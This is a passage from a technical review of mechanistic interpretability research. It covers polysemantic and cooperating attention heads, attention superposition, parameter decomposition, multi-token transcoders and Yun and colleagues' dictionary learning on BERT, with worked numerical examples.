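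The survey did find several heads that other researchers had already described, including two of three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. Kissane and colleagues also tested one head without using the autoencoders. The top features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated functions, copying a digit from earlier in the text ("Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing the random-looking part of a web address. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 increased the prediction error most on both tasks, so it does take part in both. There is no comparable test for the other 129 heads outside the first row.

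The survey provides little evidence about sharing between heads because it is designed to select the features that depend most on one head, which leaves out whatever several heads do together.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin 2026) provides weaker evidence that heads in a larger model also have several functions. Oskin recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended as the model processed passages from four novels, and sorted the attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to a word far back in the text. He excluded attention to "sinks", tokens such as the start token that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute, which made up about 60% of the total. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one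 as nearly pure.

These shares are totals over many positions, so a head that switches cleanly between two functions gets the same score as one that always blends them. The categories also depend mostly on distance, so a head that always looked for the subject of a sentence would count as diffuse, even though it has one function, because subjects can be near or far. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers. He did not ablate the heads for each operation, so the census shows that attention is widely spread, but not how many functions the heads have.

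### A head for years, split words and newlines

To examine heads in more detail, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built an interactive tool and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic model. One of their examples is a head in an early layer that researchers knew from earlier work on how the model decides where to break lines. It helps to compute the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. On a broad range of text, Luger and colleagues found three behaviours:

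- **Newlines.** The head attends from a newline to an earlier newline.
- **Years.** The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- **Split words.** The model also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head again attends from a later piece to an earlier one.

The second and third behaviours might be seen as one function, joining the pieces of something that the model has split, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head's own activations separate them. They collected the token pairs for which the head had the largest output. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to three sets of vectors: those the head uses to search, those it matches them against, and its outputs. The behaviours formed separate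 clusters in all three sets.

This is stronger evidence than a list of different-looking examples, but Luger and colleagues treat it as a way to generate hypotheses. The directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect where the head attends. They have not run a more direct test, which would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. They also chose this head because its behaviours separate cleanly, so little can be inferred from it about typical heads.

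Even here, the researchers had identified the function without knowing its full range. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, though nothing in the examples they had looked at suggested that it would stop at 1986.

### A head that looked narrower than it was

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a second head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that raises the opposite problem, because its several apparent functions may be one. They gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and asked why certain heads attended to the correct option.

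Their method breaks a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Before softmax and rescaling, the score from position i to position j is xᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ. If xᵢ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … and xⱼ = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …, multiplying out gives

score = Σ f_a g_b · (w_a W_QK w_bᵀ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of features a and b. The factors f_a and g_b show how active the features are in this text. The term in brackets is a fixed weight that shows how strongly this head connects the two features. (In practice, the features only approximate the vectors, so there are also error terms.)

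In the multiple-choice example, two features together made a large contribution. One, at the current position, represented being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The other, at the option "1945", represented "correct answer". The head then copied the option's label, B. Experiments that weakened the "correct answer" feature at one option and strengthened it at another supported this account. However, Kamath and colleagues did not expect a head's role on one prompt to be its only role.

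Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which this answer-selection head was most active. The head was active on two-speaker dialogues and sentiment-classification tasks, among other texts. It might well have counted as polysemantic by the standard of the GPT-2 survey.

But in all these cases, the head attended from a position where the model was about to mention something to a position with content that the model had marked as relevant, and then copied that content. Principal component analysis found one continuous cloud, with no separate clusters. The features involved differed from case to case, though, and the multiple-choice feature was never active together with the sentiment feature. So the researchers asked whether the head itself distinguishes the cases.

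An attention head projects residual-stream vectors into a much smaller space before comparing them, and features that are far apart in the stream can end up close together there. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but a head that only adds the two coordinates maps both to 1, so it cannot distinguish them. When Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature this way, its nearest neighbours were features for other kinds of relevant content, although these were almost at right angles to it in the residual stream. For a year feature in the line-width head, by contrast, the strongest matches all concerned years.

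Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general function, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" could describe a lot of text. Without a more precise description, they cannot search the data for counterexamples. The comparison is still a useful way to count functions, because it groups inputs by how the head treats them rather than by how similar they seem to a reader. Janiak and colleagues had no such test for head 1.4, so some of the behaviours they listed separately might turn out to be the same one.

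A third head shows the limits of studying a function on specially written prompts. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. In the head's projected space, a country's search vector pointed away from the vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was unrelated to those of cities elsewhere. The head therefore seems to pick out items that do not belong.

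On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a", because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the odd-one-out rule does explain this case. A classification based on the tokens that a head attends to, such as Oskin's or the one for head 1.4, would have missed this connection. But many other examples did not clearly fit the rule, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does.

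Others can now look for more cases. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia.

### Polysemantic heads without superposition

Luger and colleagues also make a theoretical point. A head with several functions need not involve superposition, because its output has many dimensions.

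If a neuron with output vector w has an activation of 3 for both dice and poetry, it adds 3w to the residual stream in both cases, and later layers need information from elsewhere to tell them apart. An attention head adds a vector that depends on what it copies, and this vector can vary in as many independent directions as the head has dimensions.

Suppose the line-width head adds 3u when it attends from "776" to "1" and 3v when it attends from one newline to another, where u and v have length one and are at right angles. A later layer can take the dot product with u:

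3u · u = 3 for the year

3v · u = 0 for the newline

The later layer can therefore detect from this head's output alone whether the head has found a year. The head's two functions do not interfere with each other. The part of the head that determines where it attends also has many dimensions, so it can connect "776" with "1" and newlines with newlines while keeping the connections between digits and newlines weak. The one-dimensional heads in Greenspan and Wynroe's task did not have these extra dimensions.

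Luger and colleagues make a stronger claim about neurons. They argue that a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to clarify its meaning, and that this is superposition by definition. This is too strong under the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, because in the rotated code for dice and poetry each neuron needs the other to clarify its meaning, yet there is no superposition. The argument about heads does not depend on this claim.

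An attention head whose output has many dimensions could have several functions, but it may have only one. For example, a head that copies every token unchanged needs many output dimensions for that single function. Luger and colleagues note that several current methods break attention into pieces that each write along a single direction, and that these methods can split a function such as copying into many features.

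The same difficulty affects *Beyond Components* (2025), which divides a single GPT-2 head, 9.6, into smaller functions. Other researchers had identified this head as one that copies names. The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece connects one direction on the input side with one on the output side, and σ gives its strength. In head 9.6, the strongest piece responds almost only to the first token of a sequence, while another separates who is acting from what they are doing. The paper takes this as support for the view that heads combine several overlapping functions. But every matrix can be decomposed this way, and the method always makes the directions on each side perpendicular, whether or not the model's functions use perpendicular directions. Each piece is therefore a candidate for a separate function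 and needs its own causal test.

It is also unclear whether polysemantic heads in trained models usually involve superposition. In 2024, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* acknowledged that its author had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. The line-width head might be an example, but Luger and colleagues have not determined whether its three functions overlap with those of other heads. They suspect that some attention functions are spread across several heads, though in May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

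## One attention function carried by several heads: evidence from trained models

Whether anyone has found an attention function spread over several heads depends on what kind of sharing counts. Heads cooperate if each supplies a part of the function that the others do not. They are redundant if several supply the same part, so the model could work without some of them. They are in superposition if the layer has more attention functions than heads, so the functions have to overlap, as in the toy model that fit five attention functions into two heads.

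Ablation can separate cooperation from redundancy, provided the experimenter also removes heads together. Suppose heads A and B between them add 1 to the logit of the correct token:

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A adds 0.6 and B adds 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| A adds 1, and B adds 1 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second arrangement, removing either head alone changes nothing. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, note that the backup also looks irrelevant in the intact model, so experiments that score each part separately can miss both heads. Redundant heads may well be common. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, start from the observation that many heads learn similar representations. In their mathematical model of training, the heads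 start unspecialised, then align one after another with different signals in the data.

Neither row of the table says anything about superposition, because that depends on what else A and B do.

### Heads that count characters

The best-studied case of cooperation between heads comes from text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters since the last newline, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input is tokens, which don't directly show their length in characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Claude Haiku 3.5. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width.

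A linear probe can read the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the counts lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the stream's vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variance. Ten dictionary features together cover the curve, which is another case of coarse coding, with features in place of neurons. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count rises.

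The model also uses the curve. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a newline, and replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed where the model broke the line.

Many attention heads build the curve together, each adding a piece of the bend. Gurnee and colleagues explain that no single component's output varies enough to produce the whole curve. A simplified example in two dimensions shows how straight pieces can add up to a bent one:

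| Character count | Head A adds | Head B adds | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 20 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 40 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Head A cannot distinguish 20 from 40, and head B cannot distinguish 0 from 20. The sum distinguishes all three.

Other heads compare the count with the line width. Their QK circuits rotate the curve for one to line up with the curve for the other at a particular offset, which makes the attention score large when the number of characters remaining falls within a certain range. The offset differs between heads, so if one head responded to 0–12 characters remaining and another to 8–20, a strong response from both would mean 8–12 remained. Gurnee and colleagues could also disrupt the count with what they call visual illusions, sequences of characters that divert the attention of particular heads.

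Several heads of a production language model jointly carry out one function, and interventions support this. But Luger and colleagues do not count the line-break heads as an example of attention superposition, because each head is interpretable on its own. They want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but emerges when a few heads are viewed together. They would also like a counterpart to the Hebrew feature, which no single neuron's strongest responses revealed. In attention, this would be a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have some other clear meaning when strongly active.

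This is a much stricter requirement than cooperation, and it partly concerns the researcher. Someone who studied the line-break heads one at a time would be able to make sense of each head but might miss what they do together. In the toy example with A, B and D, the same person would be wrong about what the model predicts after D.

### Taking weights apart

A few weeks before Luger and colleagues published their statement, a different method had produced what looks like a counterexample. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder decomposes its activations. Their model has 67 million parameters and four layers, with six attention heads in each. They write every weight matrix, apart from those for embedding and output, as a sum

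W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the input with v and outputs u scaled by the result. Bushnaq and colleagues call these terms subcomponents. Unlike singular value decomposition, the method allows more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns, and their directions need not be perpendicular.

A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. To choose one, the method trains the subcomponents to meet several demands at once:

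- They must add up to the original weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
- Few of them should matter at any one token position. A second network estimates each subcomponent's "causal importance" g there, from 0 to 1, and training penalises high values. A further penalty on subcomponents that matter too often discourages merging unrelated ones.
- The model's output must survive the removal of the unimportant ones, in any combination.

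To meet the last demand, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 is therefore unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to damage the output as much as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition. Training has to keep the output close to the original despite these changes.

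Testing every combination of supposedly unimportant parts matters because parts can cancel. In the solution with a copying head and a cancelling head, the two heads add 5 and −5 to the same logit whenever C is absent. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removes all supposedly unimportant parts at once could treat both heads as inactive. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5, and an adversary choosing which parts to remove will find this. Both heads then correctly count as important, since both are active.

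About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents are used, and on average 205 of them matter at a given position. They reproduce the model only roughly. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 when all subcomponents are switched on, 2.84 with random removal, and 3.02 with only the subcomponents whose importance exceeds one half. The original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after only 8% of its training compute.

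The decomposition also has limited adversarial robustness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the decomposed model (0 means identical). It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but a decomposition that fails so badly under a longer search can't yet be taken as the only correct list of the model's parts.

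### One query–key pair in several heads

To compute where to attend, each head turns the current position's vector into a query and every available position's vector into a key. The score is the dot product of the two. The layer stores the query matrices of its six heads as one tall matrix, and likewise the key matrices. A subcomponent of the tall query matrix reads a single direction v from the residual stream but writes a separate vector to each head, so it can serve all six at once. If head h receives the vector uʰ from a subcomponent, its score from position i to position j is

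scoreʰ(i, j) = Σ (xᵢ · v_c)(u_cʰ · R u_c′ʰ)(v_c′ · xⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′. (This leaves out a constant scaling.) R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions, which is how this model keeps track of word order.

The outer factors measure how active the two subcomponents are in this text, and they are the same for all heads. The middle factor is a fixed number for each head and distance. If the activities are 2 and 3, and the middle factor at a distance of one token is 0.5 in one head, 0.2 in another and 0 in a third, the pair adds 3, 1.2 and 0 to those heads' scores. The sum has the same form as the one Kamath and colleagues used to trace attention in Claude Haiku 3.5, except that it pairs pieces of the weights instead of features of the activations.

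Layer 1 of the small model has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use. Head 1 is a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the token just before, but several other heads in the layer also attend heavily to that token. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the largest in their matrices and matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. Their weights are largest in head 1 but still substantial in other heads, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads.

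Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other had almost no effect. This ablation also removes 316's interactions with key subcomponents other than 329. But on individual prompts, the researchers could subtract only the 316–329 pair's contribution from the attention scores, and this also eliminated attention to recent tokens in all of those heads.

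I would separate two things here.

The heads' attention clearly depends on weights they share. But both subcomponents are active almost everywhere, so their product works much like a fixed preference for nearby tokens, stronger in some heads than in others. The heads therefore share something simpler than a rule like "Z follows D if C came earlier".

The method also favours sharing to some extent. Two heads that look for the same direction can share one subcomponent, and the method encourages this by penalising the number of subcomponents in use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the spread of a subcomponent's weights as only weak evidence that a computation is distributed. However, the method can also find functions concentrated in fewer heads. Query subcomponent 308, which responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, has most of its weights in head 3, some in head 5 and very little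 anywhere else. It works with two key subcomponents that respond to words like "it" and "there", so that the model can detect phrases such as "there is".

### Copies or complements?

Five heads that all attend to the previous token could be duplicates, but there is good reason to expect them to carry different information from it. The residual stream of this model has 768 dimensions and each head can read only a 128-dimensional subspace, so one head cannot carry a whole vector from one position to the next. Six heads would be just enough if their subspaces did not overlap.

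Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. They left out head 4, which hardly takes part. The overlap was at or slightly below chance for reading, and at or slightly above chance for writing. Exact copies would overlap almost completely, so this favours cooperation over redundancy, but the researchers call the effects very weak. Ablating the heads' outputs singly and together, and measuring the damage to predictions, would be a more direct test than comparing weights.

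Heads in the same layer also divide a second shared function by distance. Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which is active on brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common words. This interaction appears in almost every head, but heads 0 and 5 use it to attend to such tokens a short way back, whereas head 4 seems to attend to ones much further back. The line-break heads divide their work similarly, each with a different offset.

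None of this evidence meets Luger and colleagues' criterion. Head 1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head without looking at the others, and the weaker preference in the other heads is visible in their average attention. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim superposition either. They use "attention head superposition" only for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads they spread them over, and heads can share a computation without meeting that condition.

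Their decomposition does not show how many attention functions layer 1 has. The layer's 15 query and 48 key subcomponents could form 720 pairs, far more than six heads, but a pair is not necessarily a whole function. For example, the two pairs that involve subcomponent 308 both detect "it is", and one of them also detects "there is". They could be two functions or two pieces of one.

### Do the pieces depend on the size of the dictionary?

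The same difficulty affects dictionaries of features. A larger sparse autoencoder learned three base64 features where a smaller one had learned one. Researchers use the term feature splitting when a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. This splitting makes the number of features hard to interpret.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition largely avoids this. They ran it with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use, meaning active at least once in a million tokens. When they trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

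The rule about removing parts in any combination explains the difference. Suppose part of a model copies every vector in a plane unchanged, which takes two rank-one pieces. A method that wants only one active piece per input could try to cheat by inventing a separate piece for each common input direction. For two inputs w₁ and w₂ of length one, 60 degrees apart, the pieces would be w₁w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ. Given w₁, the first piece alone returns w₁, as it should. But if the other piece is supposed to be unimportant, the adversary may switch it on, and the output becomes

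w₁ + (w₂ · w₁)w₂ = w₁ + ½w₂

This output is 32% too long, and its direction is off by about 19 degrees. Marking both pieces as important does not help, because both would then be fully on and give the same wrong output. The pieces have to add up to the copying operation, as two perpendicular pieces do. Most inputs in the plane then need both pieces.

We would hope for a steady count if the model had a definite number of parts. But a steady count does not show that the method has found the right parts, because any perpendicular pair in that plane adds up to the same copying operation. Bushnaq and colleagues show the full comparison for one language model, though they saw the same pattern in toy models and a smaller language model.

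Parameter decomposition and transcoders are closer on other measures. When each method was trained as usual, parameter decomposition preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active pieces in the MLP blocks. It no longer had a clear lead when the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, but the transcoders did worse on objectives other than the one they were trained on. In a test where a language model had to pick the odd example out, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

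### Tasks with a known solution

As with the toy models, researchers can avoid disputes about which functions to count by training transformers on artificial sequences for which they can work out the correct computation.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used a process with three hidden states. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to one of the other two, with probability x for each. It also emits one of three tokens, which gives a hint about the state. To predict the next token well, a model has to estimate the current state from the tokens so far. The researchers found that attention does this approximately, by adding a separate correction for each earlier token. A token n steps back should have an influence proportional to

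(1 − 3x)ⁿ

If x is more than one third, the number in brackets is negative and the influence changes sign at every step. Take x = 0.45, which gives −0.35. The process then stays in the same state only 10% of the time. If it was certainly in state A some steps ago, the probability that it is in A now is as follows:

| Steps since A | Probability of A now | Difference from one third |
| --- | --- | --- |
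| 1 | 0.100 | −0.233 |
| 2 | 0.415 | +0.082 |
| 3 | 0.305 | −0.029 |

Evidence for A one step ago therefore counts against A now, while evidence for A two steps ago counts slightly in its favour. A single head cannot reproduce this because softmax attention weights are never negative. One-head models learned an incomplete representation and made worse predictions. Two-head models learned the predicted solution, in which the heads' outputs point in opposite directions. One head adds the evidence from even distances, and the other subtracts the evidence from odd distances.

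Here two heads share one function because the architecture leaves no alternative. There is no crowding at all, since the heads outnumber the functions.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines sequences with several independent hidden factors. The model has to keep a separate estimate for each factor, and it represents these estimates in subspaces of the residual stream that are at right angles to one another. The division among attention heads can be less neat. In the trained transformers, a head may specialise in one factor, combine with other heads to serve one factor, or contribute to several. The outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process, meaning numbers like 1 − 3x that set how past evidence fades.

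An example shows why the spectrum could matter. Suppose one factor has the number 0.7 and another has −0.7. At an even distance n, both factors need the weight 0.7ⁿ. At an odd distance, the first needs 0.7ⁿ and the second needs −0.7ⁿ. If the factors used separate heads, the first would require one head and the second would require two. But two heads are enough in total if one attends to even distances and the other to odd distances. Both factors then use both heads, with the odd-distance head adding its evidence to the first factor and subtracting it from the second.

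### Effective subspace attention

The task determines only the total that all the heads together deliver to each factor's subspace, so the study measures that total. Its "effective subspace attention" is a single number that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits pass on to a given subspace. In a simplified form, for a factor P and positions i and j, one can write it as

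e_P(i, j) = a¹ᵢⱼs¹_P + a²ᵢⱼs²_P + …

where aʰᵢⱼ is the attention of head h from i to j and sʰ_P is the strength with which its OV circuit passes on information about P. That strength can be negative even though the attention cannot.

Suppose that factor P should receive a weight of 0.6 from the previous token and 0.2 from the one before it, while factor Q should receive 0.2 and 0.4. The tidy solution has one head with each of these attention patterns. The following two heads also work, if they send the rest of their attention to a token from which they copy nothing:

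| | Attention one token back | Attention two tokens back | Strength for P | Strength for Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

For P, the previous token contributes 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the one before it contributes 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.2. For Q, the totals are 0.2 and 0.4. Neither head's attention pattern matches the pattern required for either factor, and each head cancels part of the other's contribution, but the effective attention for each factor is exactly the same as in the tidy solution.

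An arrangement like this seems to pass the test that Luger and colleagues proposed, because the heads make sense together but not separately. Yet it has only two functions for two heads, so it resembles the rotated code for dice and poetry and involves no more superposition than that code did. Passing the test would therefore show that the individual head is the wrong unit of analysis, which matters a great deal for interpretability, but researchers would still have to count the functions to establish superposition.

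The measure works because the researchers know which subspace belongs to which factor. In a language model, they would have to find the subspaces first. A head that seems unreadable there could be polysemantic or part of a shared circuit, or the researchers could have chosen the wrong decomposition. They note that these explanations are hard to tell apart in natural language.

### Methods for recovering shared functions

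Multi-token transcoders try to find such functions without knowing them in advance. Jermyn and colleagues trained them with 100,000 features on individual layers of an 18-layer transformer. The method has three steps:

1. An encoder at each position computes the strength of each feature, much as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature k has its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns, which moves its strength to other positions.
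3. At the destination, the feature adds its own direction d_k to the output, multiplied by the strength that arrives.

If f_k(j) is the strength of feature k at position j and ℓ_kh is the share of head h in its mixture, the output at position i is

output_i = Σ_k d_k Σⱼ (ℓ_k1 a¹ᵢⱼ + ℓ_k2 a²ᵢⱼ + …) f_k(j)

The mixture also includes a pattern in which every position attends only to itself. The mixture's shares may be negative, so a transcoder could use the tidier units from the toy example with A, B and D as its features. The unit that writes (0, 0, 1) would have a share of 1 in each of the two heads, and the unit that writes (2, −2, 0) would have shares of 1 and −1.

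To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The result is evidence that many attention functions involve more than one head, but cooperation between heads could also produce it. One common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. No single head can do that, just as no single head could handle the alternating signs, so the restricted version would do poorly on it even in a layer with more heads than it needed. The result is also an average over a whole dictionary. That is presumably why the same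 company could report "significant evidence" of attention superposition in one update and no confirmed example in a later one, since nobody had traced a particular function through the heads that share it and shown that it was unreadable in each.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, also gives each feature a single output direction. Luger and colleagues explain that it learns new QK circuits, each serving a group of features, instead of reusing the original attention patterns. Sparse autoencoders like those in the survey of GPT-2's heads are applied to attention outputs, after attention has been computed. In principle, all these methods can recover a function that several heads share, because the heads' contributions add up to one net direction in the output.

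These methods differ in how much they can explain about where a model attends. A multi-token transcoder takes the model's attention patterns as given. Lorsa replaces them with its own patterns, and its QK circuits are as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads. Parameter decomposition has an advantage here because it divides the model's own QK weights into pairs that researchers can inspect and remove.

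Jermyn and colleagues first tried a replacement layer with many more heads than the original and a penalty on each head's complexity. They chose a penalty that should, in theory, give each independent skip-trigram its own head while keeping an induction function in a single head. Some heads implemented particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy, which the researchers attributed to difficulties with training. They then moved on to simpler experiments that each address one part of the problem.

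Luger and colleagues suggest trying existing methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. They expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three features, one for each behaviour, and to keep the answer-selection head as one feature with many output dimensions. If either head also shares its functions with others, a single feature in the decomposition would have to span several heads.

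## Yun et al. 2021: one dictionary for all the layers of BERT

Heads that share a function are usually in the same layer, but a feature can also extend over several layers. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to follow features through the layers of a language model. They studied BERT base, a 2018 transformer from Google with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT is trained to fill in hidden tokens in a text rather than predict the next token, so each position can attend to words on both sides.

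### A word's vector as a sum of factors

Older language systems gave every word one fixed vector. Researchers had already found that such a vector can be a weighted sum of a few more basic ones. In Yun and colleagues' example, the largest named part of the vector for "apple" is mobile technology, with a weight of 0.22. Fruit has a weight of 0.16, organisms 0.11 and desserts 0.09, and other parts make up the remaining 0.42. The vector mixes the fruit with the company because the word has only one vector for both meanings. In a transformer, the vector for "apple" changes with the context, so a sentence about baking should need less of the technology part. Yun and colleagues hypothesised that these changing vectors are also sparse sums, and they called the basic vectors transformer factors. Later work calls them dictionary features. In the paper's subtitle, "linear superposition" means only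 a weighted sum of factors, not that BERT has more features than dimensions.

Yun and colleagues used one dictionary for all the layers because skip connections carry forward what earlier layers added. If a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, the same dictionary can describe every layer. They pooled vectors from different layers and treated each vector as a separate example. The blogger credwood, who adapted their code, writes in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that Yun and colleagues used every other layer.

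### Learning the dictionary

The model for a vector x from any layer is

x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

The columns of Φ are the factors, α lists their coefficients, and ε is a small remainder. The name of the method, non-negative sparse coding, comes from the requirement that no coefficient is negative. For a given dictionary, the coefficients are the ones that minimise

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

Yun and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.03 and 3 and settled on 0.27.

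The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single factor of length one. If its dot product with x is s, the part of the expression that depends on its coefficient α is

½(s − α)² + λα

This is smallest at α = s − λ, or at zero if s is less than λ. A dot product of 2 gives a coefficient of 1.73, and a dot product of 0.2 gives zero. So a factor can have a coefficient of zero at a layer where its direction is weakly present.

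Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the coefficients for a batch of 200 vectors while the dictionary stays fixed. The second keeps the coefficients fixed and adjusts the factors to reduce the error. No factor may be longer than one, because long factors with tiny coefficients would get around the penalty. Training took 200,000 rounds, or about two days on one graphics card.

The second step also corrects for how common each word is. Otherwise, words like "the" would dominate the dictionary because they supply so many of the vectors. A vector whose token has frequency f gets the weight 1/√f, which becomes 1/f when the error is squared. A word that is a hundred times as common then counts for a hundredth as much at each occurrence, so all words have about the same total influence. This presumably makes it easier for the dictionary to include factors for single words, such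 as the one for "left" below.

Yun and colleagues ran a search of up to 1,000 steps to find the coefficients for each vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them all in one pass. Bricken and colleagues later avoided more powerful methods of this kind.

The paper appeared at a workshop in June 2021, more than a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* and more than two years before Bricken and colleagues published their autoencoders. In its May 2023 update, Anthropic credited Yun and colleagues with recovering many interpretable features from the residual stream. Its researchers were then choosing between ordinary dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders. They leaned towards autoencoders, although they had found them more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. They were also unsure whether any such decomposition was the "fundamental truth" about a model or just a convenient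 lens that reveals some features and obscures others.

### Single coordinates and importance scores

Before turning to factors, Yun and colleagues looked at each of the vectors' 768 coordinates separately and found that they had no clear meaning. This is not very surprising, since the axes of the residual stream are not special.

To find out where in the network a factor belongs, Yun et al. scored its importance at each layer by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients there. They then plotted each factor's scores as a curve over the layers. Factors that peak in the early layers and then slowly decline usually correspond to one meaning of one word. Others rise slowly and peak late. Most factors that peak after layer 6 correspond to patterns either within phrases and sentences or over longer stretches of text. The curves for these two kinds of pattern look alike, so the researchers had to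 separate them by hand. The curves for single coordinates showed no particular pattern.

The curves for factors are fairly smooth. Yun and colleagues concluded that a strong feature from an early layer persists to the last layer with gradually decreasing weight, and that abstract features develop slowly, starting in the early layers.

### How "left" becomes a verb

Yun and colleagues tested factor 30 most thoroughly. At layer 0, the words with the largest coefficients are all "left", but in several senses, including a left hand, the left wing of a party and a man who left his family. At layer 2, most of them mean departing, with exceptions such as "what was left of this tropical depression". At layer 4, Yun and colleagues found only the verb.

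They then used the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. At layer 0, the average coefficient was the same for "left" as a verb as for its other uses. A gap appeared at layer 2 and was larger at layer 4, where the coefficient of this one factor almost separated the two groups. A simple classifier that used only this number did as well as two standard tools:

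| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

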